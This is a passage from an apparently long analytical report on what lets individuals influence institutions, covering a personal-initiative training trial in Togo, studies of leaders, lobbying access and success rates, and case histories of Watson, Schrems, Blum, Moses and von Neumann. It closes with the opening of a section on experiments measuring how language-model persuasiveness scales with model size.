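Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) tried to increase agency. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 owners of very small businesses in Togo to three groups of 500. One group received an established business course on basic finance and marketing, another received training in personal initiative, and the third received no training.

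The psychologist Michael Frese developed the initiative training. According to an account of the trial published by the World Bank, the training aimed to get owners to start things themselves, anticipate problems, overcome obstacles, and keep looking for new opportunities and ways to set their business apart. This is close to the definition of agency, though learning to spot opportunities also involves some strategic skill.

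Over the next two years, Campos and colleagues surveyed the businesses four times. Initiative training raised profits by 30% compared with no training. The standard course raised them by 11%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the initiative training cost 756 dollars per person and raised profits by 60 dollars a month. At that rate, it paid for itself in about a year. The gains appeared among both women and men, and in businesses of all sizes.

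Because assignment was random, differences in intelligence between the groups are unlikely to explain the gain. The standard course cost about as much, so the attention and encouragement that come with any course are also unlikely to explain all of it. The main weakness is that owners reported their own profits in surveys, and those who had just learned to think of themselves as enterprising may have given more optimistic answers.

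The owners were also a selected group. The programme attracted applicants through a four-month publicity campaign in Lomé, the capital, according to the supplement by Campos and colleagues, so everyone in the trial had already shown the initiative to apply. The training might do less for people who would never have applied, or more if they have more to learn.

The trial shows that training can make people more enterprising and increase their earnings as a result. It does not show that agency matters more than intelligence, because it included no treatment that raised intelligence. Profit is also not the same as influence. The gain was 60 dollars a month, or 30%, which implies that similar untrained businesses earned about 200 dollars a month. Some of the extra sales may have been taken from nearby businesses.

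### From small groups to large institutions

Participants in these experiments start with much of what someone trying to change an institution has to obtain alone. Negotiators have a counterpart who is ready to talk, managers have authority over their teams, and all of them know the goal and when the session will end. The experiments therefore measure what people can do once they have access and omit most of the work of gaining it, so they probably understate the importance of agency and strategic skill.

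They may understate the importance of intelligence too, because eight minutes is too short to learn how a complicated organisation works. A bright official may need years to master a ministry's rules, and the benefit of learning faster would build up over that time. The guessing game slightly supports this idea, since abler players adapted better to their opponents. The retail data don't support it, because Raven's matrices failed to predict performance in a job where people had months or years to learn.

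The size of an organization also changes the work of leading it. A manager with two workers can find a bottleneck by asking both of them, but the head of an agency with thousands of employees depends on reports from people who may have reasons to hide it. Even the store managers, who come closest to real institutional leaders in these studies, each ran a single store under common rules while headquarters set the strategy.

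The owners in Togo could act on an idea without anyone's permission, an advantage few people in institutions have. An owner in Lomé who decides to sell a new product can put it on the counter the next morning. Tomas acted just as promptly on the purchasing rule, but he needed other people's votes to change it.

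## Access, experience and procedure in lobbying, courts and legislatures

Before comparing the qualities that help people influence institutions, we need to know how much one person can change. National leaders are a good test, because if replacing the most powerful person in a country made no difference, anyone's intelligence or drive would explain little. But it is hard to measure leaders' effects by comparing growth rates, because the economy also affects who leads. American voters are more likely to re-elect a government during a boom, and coups are rarer in countries that are growing fast.

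Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political or economic causes. Among 1,108 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough economic data. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and after the death. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times.

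In fact it changed more. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce, and a formula converts this into the size of a leader's effect:

θ = σ · √((J − 1) / (T(1 − ρ)))

J, here 1.31, is the variance of the changes in growth around leaders' deaths divided by the normal variance. The normal spread of yearly growth, σ, is about 6 percentage points, T is the five years on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If ρ is zero, a leader who is one standard deviation better for growth, for whatever reason, adds about 1.5 percentage points to it every year. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change was close to zero. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

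The effect appeared in autocracies, where a difference of one SD in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. In democracies, Jones and Olken detected no change in growth in their main tests, and no change in inflation either. One explanation is that parliaments, parties and other institutions limit what a democratic leader can do. Another is that the successor resembles the leader who died, since a deputy or a party colleague often takes over in a democracy. When ρ is close to 1, J stays close to 1 however much leaders matter. Autocracies with political parties showed no effect either, which fits both explanations, because a ruling party can restrain a leader and also choose a similar successor.

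These results are stronger evidence about the authority of the post than about the person in it. Few people can block an autocrat's decisions, so those decisions affect the whole economy whether the autocrat is brilliant or foolish. The researchers had no measure of intelligence, and neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted how growth would change after the leader's death. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is also hard to tell which leaders were good for growth.

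### What clients buy from lobbyists

Most people who want to change a policy have no authority over it and have to persuade someone who does. In the United States, many of them hire lobbyists to contact members of Congress and officials for them. Federal law requires lobbying firms to report what each client paid, which issues the work covered and which lobbyists did it, so researchers can see what clients pay for.

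Former government employees make up about 42% of the lobbyists at these firms but bring in 56% of the revenue. Their contacts could explain this, but so could their ability or their knowledge of how government works, which is the explanation that lobbyists themselves often give. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator retires or loses an election, former aides know as much about legislation as they did the day before, but they no longer have a friend in the Senate. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

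log R = α + β · P + controls

where R is the revenue from a lobbyist's contracts in a given half-year and P is the number of the lobbyist's former employers still in Congress. Each lobbyist has a separate α, which absorbs everything about that person that stays the same, including intelligence and education. The β therefore comes from comparing lobbyists with themselves, before and after they lose a connection. The controls include the lobbyist's experience and any change that affected everyone connected to the same party and chamber, such as a party losing its majority.

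Lobbying revenue for a senator's former aides fell by 24% when the senator left office. For a typical former aide, that is about $182,000 a year, although colleagues who worked on the same contracts shared the loss. The timing supports the idea that losing the connection caused the drop, because revenue was not declining beforehand and fell in the first half-year after the senator left. It was still about 20% lower three years later. The estimate for former aides to members of the House of Representatives was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

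The lobbyist's loss of revenue also depended on which committees the departing politician had sat on. It was 36% for a senator on the Finance Committee and 31% for one on the Appropriations Committee, which have large powers over taxes and spending. Former aides to representatives on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35%. If the politician had sat on none of the powerful committees in the comparison, the lobbyist's revenue did not fall detectably.

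Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that access to serving politicians is a scarce asset. What they call access may include some knowledge. A former aide knows which arguments a senator finds convincing and which voters the senator worries about, and this knowledge also loses its value when the senator leaves office. The study measures fees, which are at best indirect evidence of influence. Clients presumably expect something for their money, but the researchers did not check whether lobbyists with better connections changed more laws.

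Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared connections with expertise across the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. Donations did not rise when a politician gained a more important committee post, as they would if lobbyists were simply buying favour, which suggests that donations can indicate a personal relationship. But the measure misses many relationships. Only 39% of lobbyists with a relative in Congress had donated to that relative. To measure expertise, they counted lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work, measured in dollars, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

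One test used politicians who moved between committees. Suppose a health care lobbyist has a friend who moves from a health committee to a defence committee. The lobbyist should stay with health care if their main asset is expertise, but start working on defence if it is the friendship. Connected lobbyists were more likely than others to take up the politician's new issues. The overlap in new issues was between 17% and 77% higher, depending on how the researchers adjusted for differences between lobbyists and politicians. They found this pattern only when the lobbyist and politician belonged to the same party.

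The evidence for expertise is less direct. In theory, a politician learns more from two advisers with opposite biases than from one, because each can expose the other's exaggerations. Politicians who want information should therefore be more willing to deal with lobbyists from the other party who are experts. Among lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of specialists belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists. So expertise seems to help some lobbyists get a hearing from politicians who would otherwise ignore them.

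Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. Bertrand and colleagues compared contracts that covered the same issues and named the same number of lobbyists. A contract was worth 3% to 5% more if the team included a specialist in one of its issues, and 8% to 10% more if it included someone connected to a politician who worked on one of those issues. In an analysis of individual lobbyists active for at least six years, those with at least five connections brought in roughly 6% to 10% more revenue, while specialists brought in no more than non-specialists.

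The higher price of connections reflects how hard they are to replace, not how important they are. For example, a drug company that wants a senator to understand a flaw in a patent bill needs both someone who can analyze the bill and someone whose calls the senator returns. If forty lawyers could master the bill in a month but the senator returns calls from only three people, those three can charge more. The records support this account. Lobbyists earned more when their party was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because non-specialists started working on it too. If bright generalists can learn a subject quickly, intelligence may be very useful in lobbying without earning lobbyists extra pay.

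Access is scarce partly because politicians have little time and cannot easily check what strangers tell them. John Boehner, a Republican leader in the House, wrote in 2006 that without long-standing personal relationships, members had no way to tell honest lobbyists from misleading ones. Being more intelligent does not solve this problem for a newcomer, because a clever stranger may also be better at misleading people.

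### How often campaigns fail

Famous victories give a poor idea of how often campaigns succeed, because people rarely write about failed proposals. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, therefore drew a random sample of lobbyists' work. They selected organisations from official lobbying reports, giving those that lobbied more a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one about the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that clinical social workers receive in nursing homes. The researchers then followed each issue for four years.

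Policy had not changed at all on almost seven in ten of the 98 issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four years. When policy did change, the change was more than twice as likely to be large as modest. Lobbying had lasted at least six years on 62 of the issues. Persistence is part of agency, but opponents on issues like these are often persistent too, so it may be a requirement for taking part rather than an advantage.

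This base rate needs some care, because a failed campaign for change is also a successful defence of the existing policy, which was the most common goal in the study. For people who want change, the figure of about four in ten overstates their success, because it includes modest changes that gave them only part of what they wanted. On 22 issues, several groups were pushing for different changes and could not all win. Some changes might also have happened without lobbying, in which case they would not count as influence in Dahl's sense.

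Other factors make the figure too pessimistic. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that the researchers might have seen more campaigns succeed if they had followed them for longer than four years. The sample may also contain too few quick victories, because on any given day a lobbyist is more likely to be working on a dispute that lasts ten years than on one that ends in a month.

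Baumgartner and colleagues combined ten measures of resources, including lobbying budgets, campaign donations and membership, and found only a weak relation with lobbying success. One reason is that wealthy organisations often face wealthy opponents. The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 issues. The richer side got some change on five of the twelve issues where it wanted change, and won on six of the seven where it was defending existing policy.

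The position of the president's administration mattered more. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first two years, holding other factors constant. A side's relative resources are its own resources minus its opponents'.

| | Existing policy survives, for a side defending it | Policy changes, for a side seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| Low relative resources (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
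| High relative resources (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not working against this side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration working against this side | 29% | 6% |

In Dahl's terms, moving from low to high relative resources raises the chance of success by 0.18 for defenders and 0.15 for challengers, while an administration that pushes for change lowers the defenders' chance by 0.59. The last figure may overstate the president's influence, since presidents can choose to fight where they expect to win, and it rests on only twelve issues. But it is consistent with the evidence on leaders and lobbyists that formal authority makes a large difference. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials, and campaigns with allies among committee leaders or agency officials did better, whereas having more allies hardly helped.

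A dispute over mining shows how an official can change policy without a vote in Congress by interpreting an existing law. In 1997, John Leshy, the chief lawyer of the US Department of the Interior, issued an opinion arguing that an 1872 mining law allowed only one mill site, a facility for processing ore, on each mining claim. This limit threatened to make large mines impractical. The mining industry tried to get Congress to reverse the policy and won in the Senate but not in the House. By the end of 1999, it had obtained an exemption for only one proposed mine. After George W. Bush became president, his appointees withdrew the policy.

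Finding that argument in a 125-year-old law took legal knowledge and probably considerable intelligence. But mining companies could have ignored the same argument if a law professor had published it. It worked because Leshy had President Clinton's approval and held an office whose opinions bind the department, and it stopped working when other people held the two men's offices.

### Courts and legislatures

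Lawsuits can help people without connections influence institutions, because a judge has to rule on a properly filed case from anyone with standing (the legal right to bring it), whereas a senator can ignore a letter. Knowledge of procedure can therefore partly replace access, which makes courts attractive to individual campaigners. An AI agent, however, has no standing of its own. Only 9% of the sides that Baumgartner and colleagues studied filed a lawsuit. That figure is probably too low for advocacy in general, because the researchers interviewed staff who deal with Congress, and the lawyers who plan lawsuits usually work in another department.

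Lawyers are useful for comparing intelligence with experience because their results are public and many attended law schools that select partly on a reasoning test. But a senior lawyer may win more often because clients with strong cases can afford her. A fair comparison needs cases that reach lawyers at random, for example from an office that gives each new defendant to the next lawyer on a list. Even then, the prestige of a law school is a rough proxy for test scores, since it also reflects college grades, ambition and often family money. Graduates of famous schools who take modestly paid public work may also differ from their classmates. If all the lawyers in an office have fairly high scores, the narrow range of scores will further shrink the apparent effect of intelligence. The weakest lawyers may also leave early, in which case average results would rise with experience even if no individual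 lawyer improved.

Legislatures raise the same difficulty, since a politician who gets many bills passed may be skilful or may simply chair the right committee. In the lobbying records, a friendship with a senator was worth about a third of a lobbyist's revenue if the senator sat on the Finance Committee, but had no measurable value if the senator sat on neither of the two main committees. A count of bills passed will therefore overstate a legislator's personal skill unless it is adjusted for committee posts and seniority. A better test would follow the same legislators as they gain and lose these posts, as the study of former aides did with lobbyists.

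But adjusting for position can also hide skill, because skilful politicians may get better positions. Luck affects who gets these positions too. Bertrand and colleagues found that legislators were more likely to change committees when more seats opened on committees ranked above their own. Someone who enters Congress just before several senior members retire may get a powerful seat years earlier than an equally able colleague.

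### How people gain access

None of these studies measured intelligence, and the study of former aides was designed to cancel out its effect. If a lobbyist with an IQ of 130 and another with an IQ of 100 each lose 24% of their revenue when their senators leave, the drop shows what the connection was worth to each of them, but not why one might have earned twice as much as the other beforehand.

Intelligence may also have helped lobbyists get their connections. Suppose a graduate gets a job in a senator's office because she writes a better policy memo than her rival. Clients who later pay for her access to the senator are paying for a connection she might not have had if she were less intelligent. The Swedish registers make this plausible for elected politicians, since parties there place candidates with higher test scores nearer the top of their lists. The strength of the link for congressional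 aides and lobbyists is unknown.

Other routes to access depend less on reasoning. Bertrand and colleagues found that former members of Congress were 14 percentage points more likely than other lobbyists to have five or more political connections, and people who had worked in the White House were 10 points more likely. People build these connections over years of working together, and agency may matter as much as intelligence in making and keeping them. Large lobbying firms also employ few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

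People with access do not fully control how long it lasts. A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist can lose a quarter of her revenue when the senator she worked for loses an election, even if she chose him carefully and served him well for a decade.

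## Case histories of individuals who changed institutions

Case histories can show how one person got a decision changed, while lobbying records cover thousands of people but contain little about this. For each person below, the main questions are what they were trying to change, which institutional powers or procedures they used, what money and allies they had, how long it took and what opponents could have done. Gregory Watson, Max Schrems, Edward Blum and Robert Moses all relied heavily on such powers or procedures, while John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the US Air Force on missiles, relied mostly on his intellect and reputation.

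### Gregory Watson and the Twenty-seventh Amendment

In 1982, Watson, a 19-year-old student at the University of Texas, had to write a paper on American government. In a library book he found a proposed amendment to the US Constitution that Congress had sent to the states in 1789 but too few had ratified. It would delay any change in congressional pay until after the next election. Elkins explains in *Underestimated but Undeterred* that most amendments proposed since 1917 have had a deadline for ratification, but this one had none. Watson argued that the states could still ratify it. A teaching assistant gave the paper a poor grade, and the lecturer, Sharon Waite, refused to change it.

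Watson decided to get the amendment ratified, which required the approval of 38 of the 50 states, and paid for the campaign himself. He had a little political access through a part-time job he had just started with a Texas state representative (Marchant, 2017, *Recognizing the 25th Anniversary of the Unique Ratification of the 27th Amendment*). He also chose his first targets well. In 1981, Congress had hidden a tax break for its own members in a bill to help coal miners with lung disease. According to Legal Examiner's *Congress can’t give itself an immediate raise. Thank this guy*, Watson wrote to members who were trying to repeal it and asked them which legislators in their home states might help.

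MPR News' *The bad grade that changed the U.S. constitution* (2017) recounts that most of the politicians Watson wrote to never answered, and some replied that the amendment was too old. But Senator William Cohen of Maine passed the idea on, and Maine ratified the amendment in 1983. Colorado followed in 1984 and five more states in 1985. Watson kept writing to state legislators, which he later called labour-intensive rather than difficult.

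Legal opinion was mostly against Watson. Bomboy (2024), in *How a college term paper led to a constitutional amendment*, cites a 1921 Supreme Court ruling which implied that states should deal with amendments promptly. Watson relied on a 1939 ruling that left timing to Congress, and he made sure that many states cited it when they ratified. Walter Dellinger, a law professor at Duke University, still called the amendment clearly dead in 1989, three years before it became part of the Constitution. Michigan seemed to have cast the deciding vote on 7 May 1992, but Kentucky had ratified the amendment in 1792. If Kentucky's ratification counts, Alabama had cast the deciding vote two days before Michigan.

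Thirteen state legislatures could have blocked the amendment by doing nothing, and Congress could have declared it expired. But anyone who opposed it would have seemed to be defending politicians' pay rises. The Senate endorsed it by 99 to 0 and the House by 414 to 3.

Much of this account comes from Watson himself, but the dates support it. Between 1792 and 1982, only Ohio and Wyoming ratified the amendment, both in protest at a congressional pay rise. From 1983 to 5 May 1992, 29 states ratified it. Public anger about pay certainly helped, but it had not been enough before. Watson therefore probably had a large influence on whether the amendment passed. The amendment had a smaller effect on Congress, because a 1989 law already delayed pay rises in the same way.

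### Max Schrems and the data agreements

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies had access to Europeans' data held by companies such as Facebook. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it remains adequately protected, and since 2000 the European Commission had accepted US protection as sufficient under a decision called Safe Harbour. On 25 June 2013, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data protection* (2019), the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner, Facebook's regulator, about the company's data transfers to the US.

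The commissioner declined to investigate because Safe Harbour seemed to settle the matter. He called the complaint "frivolous and vexatious", which in Irish law means hopeless rather than silly, as IAPP's *Court rules Irish DPC must investigate Schrems* explains. The refusal gave Schrems a formal decision to challenge in the Irish High Court. According to The Irish Times' *High Court refers Facebook privacy case to Europe*, the judge said Schrems had to lose if the commissioner could not look beyond Safe Harbour. He asked the EU's highest court whether the commissioner could do so.

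The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-362/14 Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) allowed national regulators to examine such complaints. It also declared Safe Harbour invalid, which no other court had the power to do. This ended the first agreement little more than two years after the complaint. Schrems had needed an answer from each institution in turn, and even the regulator's unfavourable answer brought him closer to the court that could help him.

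Schrems had some money and support. FLAC's *Max Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* reports that the public had donated about €55,000, though for 22 other complaints against Facebook. The High Court capped his liability for legal costs at €10,000, the first order of its kind in Ireland. Without that cap, he might have had to drop the case. The High Court of Ireland's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner (No.2)* records that a campaign group, Digital Rights Ireland, also applied to assist the court.

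His opponents mainly responded by negotiating new agreements. The EU and the United States replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield, which the Court of Justice also struck down, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Top EU court says ‘Privacy Shield’ is invalid* (2020). They agreed on a third version in 2023. Regulators could also delay. Computer Weekly's *Schrems steps up pressure on Irish Data Protection Commissioner* quotes a letter in which Schrems wrote that the commissioner had not acted on his original complaint after seven years. His organisation, noyb, then filed 101 complaints against companies that were still sending data to the United States. It has won some of these and lost others, and noyb's *Data Transfers* lists several as pending after more than four years.

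Schrems therefore clearly influenced the agreements, but he had much less influence on the transfers, which continue. Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026) reports that he announced another legal challenge in July 2026. It follows a US Supreme Court ruling on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues has major consequences for the current agreement.

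### Edward Blum and his plaintiffs

Blum, a former stockbroker who is not a lawyer, wanted American courts to stop universities and governments from taking race into account. He usually lacked standing to sue, so he looked for people and governments that had it. Mother Jones (2016) describes how he recruited Abigail Fisher for a case against the University of Texas and found her a lawyer and financing. The ABA Journal's *Ex-Stockbroker Is Behind Supreme Court Cases Challenging Race in Admissions* cites a Reuters report that he worked largely on his own, with money from a handful of conservative donors.

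According to The Nation's *Affirmative Action Is in the Supreme Court’s Crosshairs*, he sued Texas over electoral districts drawn by race, won in the Supreme Court in 1996 and had left stockbroking by the late 1990s. In 2013, in a case he brought on behalf of Shelby County, Alabama, the court struck down key parts of the Voting Rights Act. Those provisions had required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. He lost the Fisher case in 2016. By then he had founded another organisation, Students for Fair Admissions (2014), and looked for Asian American plaintiffs for new cases. The court ruled for his side in 2023. The New York Sun's *Conservative Strategist Behind Supreme Court’s College Affirmative Action Case* describes the ruling as his first major victory on admissions after two failed attempts.

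Between Blum's defeat in the Fisher case and his victory in 2023, President Trump appointed three of the nine justices. Because both the plaintiffs and the justices had changed, nobody can tell from the result how much Blum's new strategy contributed. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Blum and the conservative “colorblindness” crusade* calls his plaintiffs "astonishingly weak", pointing to Shelby County's poor record on voting rights. If that is right, his success owes less to his choice of plaintiffs and more to the justices' views. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet the man trying to end affirmative action*, a case needs sound arguments, good plaintiffs, significant resources and at least four justices willing to hear it. Blum could arrange all of these except the justices.

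Opponents could dispute whether Blum's plaintiffs had the right to sue. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, pointed out that the leaders of Students for Fair Admissions were Blum, Fisher and Fisher's father. The University of North Carolina argued that the group was not a genuine membership organisation, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

Blum also has institutional ties that the usual picture of him as an amateur working alone leaves out. According to a profile by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, he has been a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, since 2005 and runs a legal foundation formed that year. Other conservative groups might eventually have brought similar cases without him, so his influence may partly be that the court decided them sooner.

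### Robert Moses and the bondholders

Robert Moses wanted lasting control over what New York built, so he wrote his powers into law. According to *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015), he dominated the city's public works from 1934, when Mayor Fiorello La Guardia made him the first citywide parks commissioner, until 1968.

Robert Moses already ran state parks on Long Island when Fiorello La Guardia wanted him to run New York City's parks, so he could refuse the job, and he set conditions for taking it. The city had to merge its five parks departments into one, put him in charge of its parkways and let him keep his state posts. Political observers could not remember anyone holding high office in both the city and the state at once. Moses was also interested in the planned Triborough Bridge, which would make it easier for city residents to reach his parks on Long Island.

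The bridge became the basis of much of his power. A public authority built and ran it. Randolph's *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool* describes such authorities as hybrids that collect fees, borrow money and build with little government interference. An authority would normally repay its bonds from tolls and then close, but Moses drafted legislation that let Triborough issue new bonds, so it could spend its tolls on further projects and had no fixed closing date.

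Bonds also helped to protect an authority's powers. In a statute for another New York authority, published by the New York State Senate, the state promises bondholders not to limit or alter the authority's rights until the authority has repaid them. The US Constitution limits states' power to break their contracts, so bondholders could sue a state that went back on such a promise. An official who wants to curb the authority therefore has to deal with its investors as well as its chairman, and the authority can extend this protection by continuing to borrow.

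Legislators could most easily have limited Robert Moses's power before they passed the bills that granted it, when they could still strike out a clause. Once investors had bought the Triborough authority's bonds, change was much harder but still possible. In 1968 the authority merged with the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, and Moses lost his post as chairman.

It is hard to say what New York would have built without Robert Moses. Ballon and Jackson place him in the city's long tradition of ambitious public works, including the Brooklyn Bridge and the subway, but consider him "in a league of his own". The city would surely have built roads and bridges under someone else, though perhaps fewer and in different neighbourhoods.

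### John von Neumann and the missile committee

American commanders had understood since the Second World War that guided missiles would be important, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) explains. But an early thermonuclear device weighed about 60,000 pounds, far too much for a missile to carry to another continent. In August 1953, according to the National Park Service, the Soviet Union exploded its own hydrogen bomb, and many US military experts believed the Soviets could soon deliver one by missile.

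Trevor Gardner, an assistant to the Secretary of the Air Force, set up a committee of leading scientists under von Neumann and asked it to predict the weight and power of warheads six or seven years ahead. The committee concluded that much lighter warheads would soon be possible. In 1954 it recommended that the Air Force speed up its work on intercontinental missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*. The President and the National Security Council then gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the same magazine's *USAF's Missile Program*.

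Von Neumann's intellect helped him both make the forecast and get it believed. Few people understood enough physics and engineering to make it, and officials who could not check it had to decide whose forecast to trust. Lobbyists earn similar trust through long personal relationships. Von Neumann's scientific reputation and years of work on weapons gave Gardner good reason to believe him and to expect that others would too.

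Von Neumann had no authority to act on his own advice, though. Officials could have shelved the report or asked other scientists. Officials who already favour a programme can also choose advisers likely to support it, and a famous name then makes the decision easier to defend. Von Neumann was also not the only source of such advice. Bruno Augenstein of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, was studying the same problem and warned that losing the missile race would be catastrophic. The programme might therefore have accelerated without von Neumann, though perhaps more slowly.

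Exceptional intellect did not guarantee lasting access to institutions. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. Officials had stopped trusting him, and his ability as a physicist could not make up for that.

### How the cases compare

| Person | Time | Money | Helpful circumstances | Who made the decision |
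|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 10 years | His own | Anger over congressional pay | State legislatures, then Congress |
| Schrems | 2 years to the first ruling, 7 to the second | Public donations, limited legal costs | Snowden's disclosures | EU Court of Justice |
| Blum | About 15 years from recruiting Fisher to the 2023 ruling | Conservative donors | New Supreme Court justices | US Supreme Court |
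| Moses | 34 years in power | Tolls and bonds | A mayor who wanted him | Often Moses himself |
| Von Neumann | About six months from the Soviet test to the report | Government funds | Lighter warheads, the Soviet test | The Air Force and the President |

Only Watson used a neglected rule. Schrems took the ordinary step of complaining to a regulator, and Blum organised test cases with carefully chosen plaintiffs, a method with a long history in American law. Moses took a familiar kind of organisation and changed its borrowing rules. Schrems and Blum both used procedures that made it difficult for an institution to ignore them. State legislators could ignore Watson, and many did for years, but he needed their approval only once and could keep asking.

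Persistence is especially useful when people can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Someone with a single attempt would need a plan thirteen times as likely to succeed to do as well. Intelligence and strategic skill mainly raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, while agency mainly raises the number of attempts. This calculation exaggerates the value of trying again, because failures are rarely independent. A court that has rejected an argument is likely to reject it again unless the judges or the argument change. Blum's later success came after both had changed.

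Money mattered most in the courts. Watson could afford his own postage, but Blum's cases needed lawyers for years, and Schrems might have given up without a limit on his costs. Moses was the only one whose source of influence produced its own money, so each project could help pay for the next. All five benefited from timing they had little control over. Watson quickly made use of anger about congressional pay, and Schrems of Snowden's disclosures, though neither man had caused them.

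Intellect clearly mattered most for von Neumann. Its role in the other cases is harder to judge, because they all involved legal or financial material that many people would struggle with. Education is also a poor guide, since Moses had a doctorate and Watson never finished college.

### Finding a lever as a feat of intelligence

One could object that finding an overlooked rule takes intelligence. Watson had to notice a missing deadline and understand why a ruling from 1939 mattered more than one from 1921. If researchers gave many people the same law library and goal, those with higher test scores would probably find more usable rules, just as more able players did better in the guessing game.

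But Watson's reasoning does not seem to have set him apart. Legislators in Ohio and Wyoming had found the same amendment and used it in protest. Waite, her assistant and Dellinger all considered the argument and rejected it, and it would be odd to conclude that a 19-year-old reasoned better than all of them. In 1982 nobody could have determined from the law alone whether the argument was right, because that depended on whether Congress would accept the amendment. By 1992, Watson's campaign had helped make it politically damaging for Congress to refuse. The sceptics were partly wrong because they did not expect anyone to campaign for ten years.

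Watson has been just as persistent with a problem that took much less working out. Thousands of people must have noticed that street-name signs were missing in Austin, but Elkins reports that Watson has petitioned the city into putting up more than 200 of them since 2010.

The reply would also become true by definition if every successful use of a rule counted as intelligence. To test it, researchers would have to record separately who finds a usable rule and which of those people act on it. If test scores predicted who finds a rule but not who acts on it, both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

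### What successful cases leave out

Case histories can show that a method is possible and how it works. Correlations would not have revealed that a regulator's refusal can help the person who complained, or that selling bonds can protect a chairman's powers. But case histories cannot show how often such methods work, because failed campaigners leave few records and attract few biographers.

Suppose that 10,000 people each spend ten years on a campaign like Watson's and two of them succeed. A historian who interviews those two will find that both were extremely persistent, though so were the other 9,998. Persistence may have been necessary, but it would be a very poor predictor of success. The same problem arises with intelligence if the historian studies only brilliant advisers whose advice a government followed.

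Proposed constitutional amendments also rarely succeed. Elkins counts almost 14,000 proposals in Congress since 1789, of which 27 became amendments, or about one in 500. Many of these proposals repeat the same idea, so a distinct idea may have a better chance, but the count leaves out efforts that never reached Congress, which would lower the success rate.

The selection of famous cases also favours certain kinds of people. Elkins writes that the defiance and self-reliance in Watson's story first drew him to it. Journalists probably have similar tastes, and a student who amends the Constitution makes a better story than a committee of lawyers who do the same. Well-known cases may therefore overstate how often outsiders succeed compared with experienced professionals.

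A partial remedy is to look for other people who tried the same method. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged the 2023 data agreement in one of Europe's top courts and lost. His appeal is before the Court of Justice, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). Watson's method can be checked in a similar way. Four other old amendments without a deadline were still waiting for ratification in 1992, and none of them has become part of the Constitution since. One, also from 1789, could expand the House of Representatives to about 6,000 members, and persistent letter-writing alone would not persuade 38 states to support that.

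## AI systems tested and observed as influencers

Researchers can randomly vary the ability of an AI system that tries to influence people, which they could not do with a human influencer. They can give a large model and a small one the same task, or give one model several sets of instructions, and randomly assign each participant to a version. But the tasks are far easier than changing an institution. In most of the persuasion experiments, an AI system exchanges text messages with a paid participant for about ten minutes.

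### Model size, training and instructions

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and later also at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led four large studies of persuasion. In the earliest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, studied single messages. They had 24 language models write 720 short texts on ten American political issues. They then asked 25,982 Americans, most of whom had just read a message, how far they agreed with a policy. The researchers measured a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and estimated that

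difference in persuasion = 1.26 · ln(N₂ / N₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of two models and the difference is in percentage points of agreement. Ten times as many parameters add 1.26 × 2.30 = 2.9 points, so going from 7 to 70 billion parameters helps as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, which costs far more.

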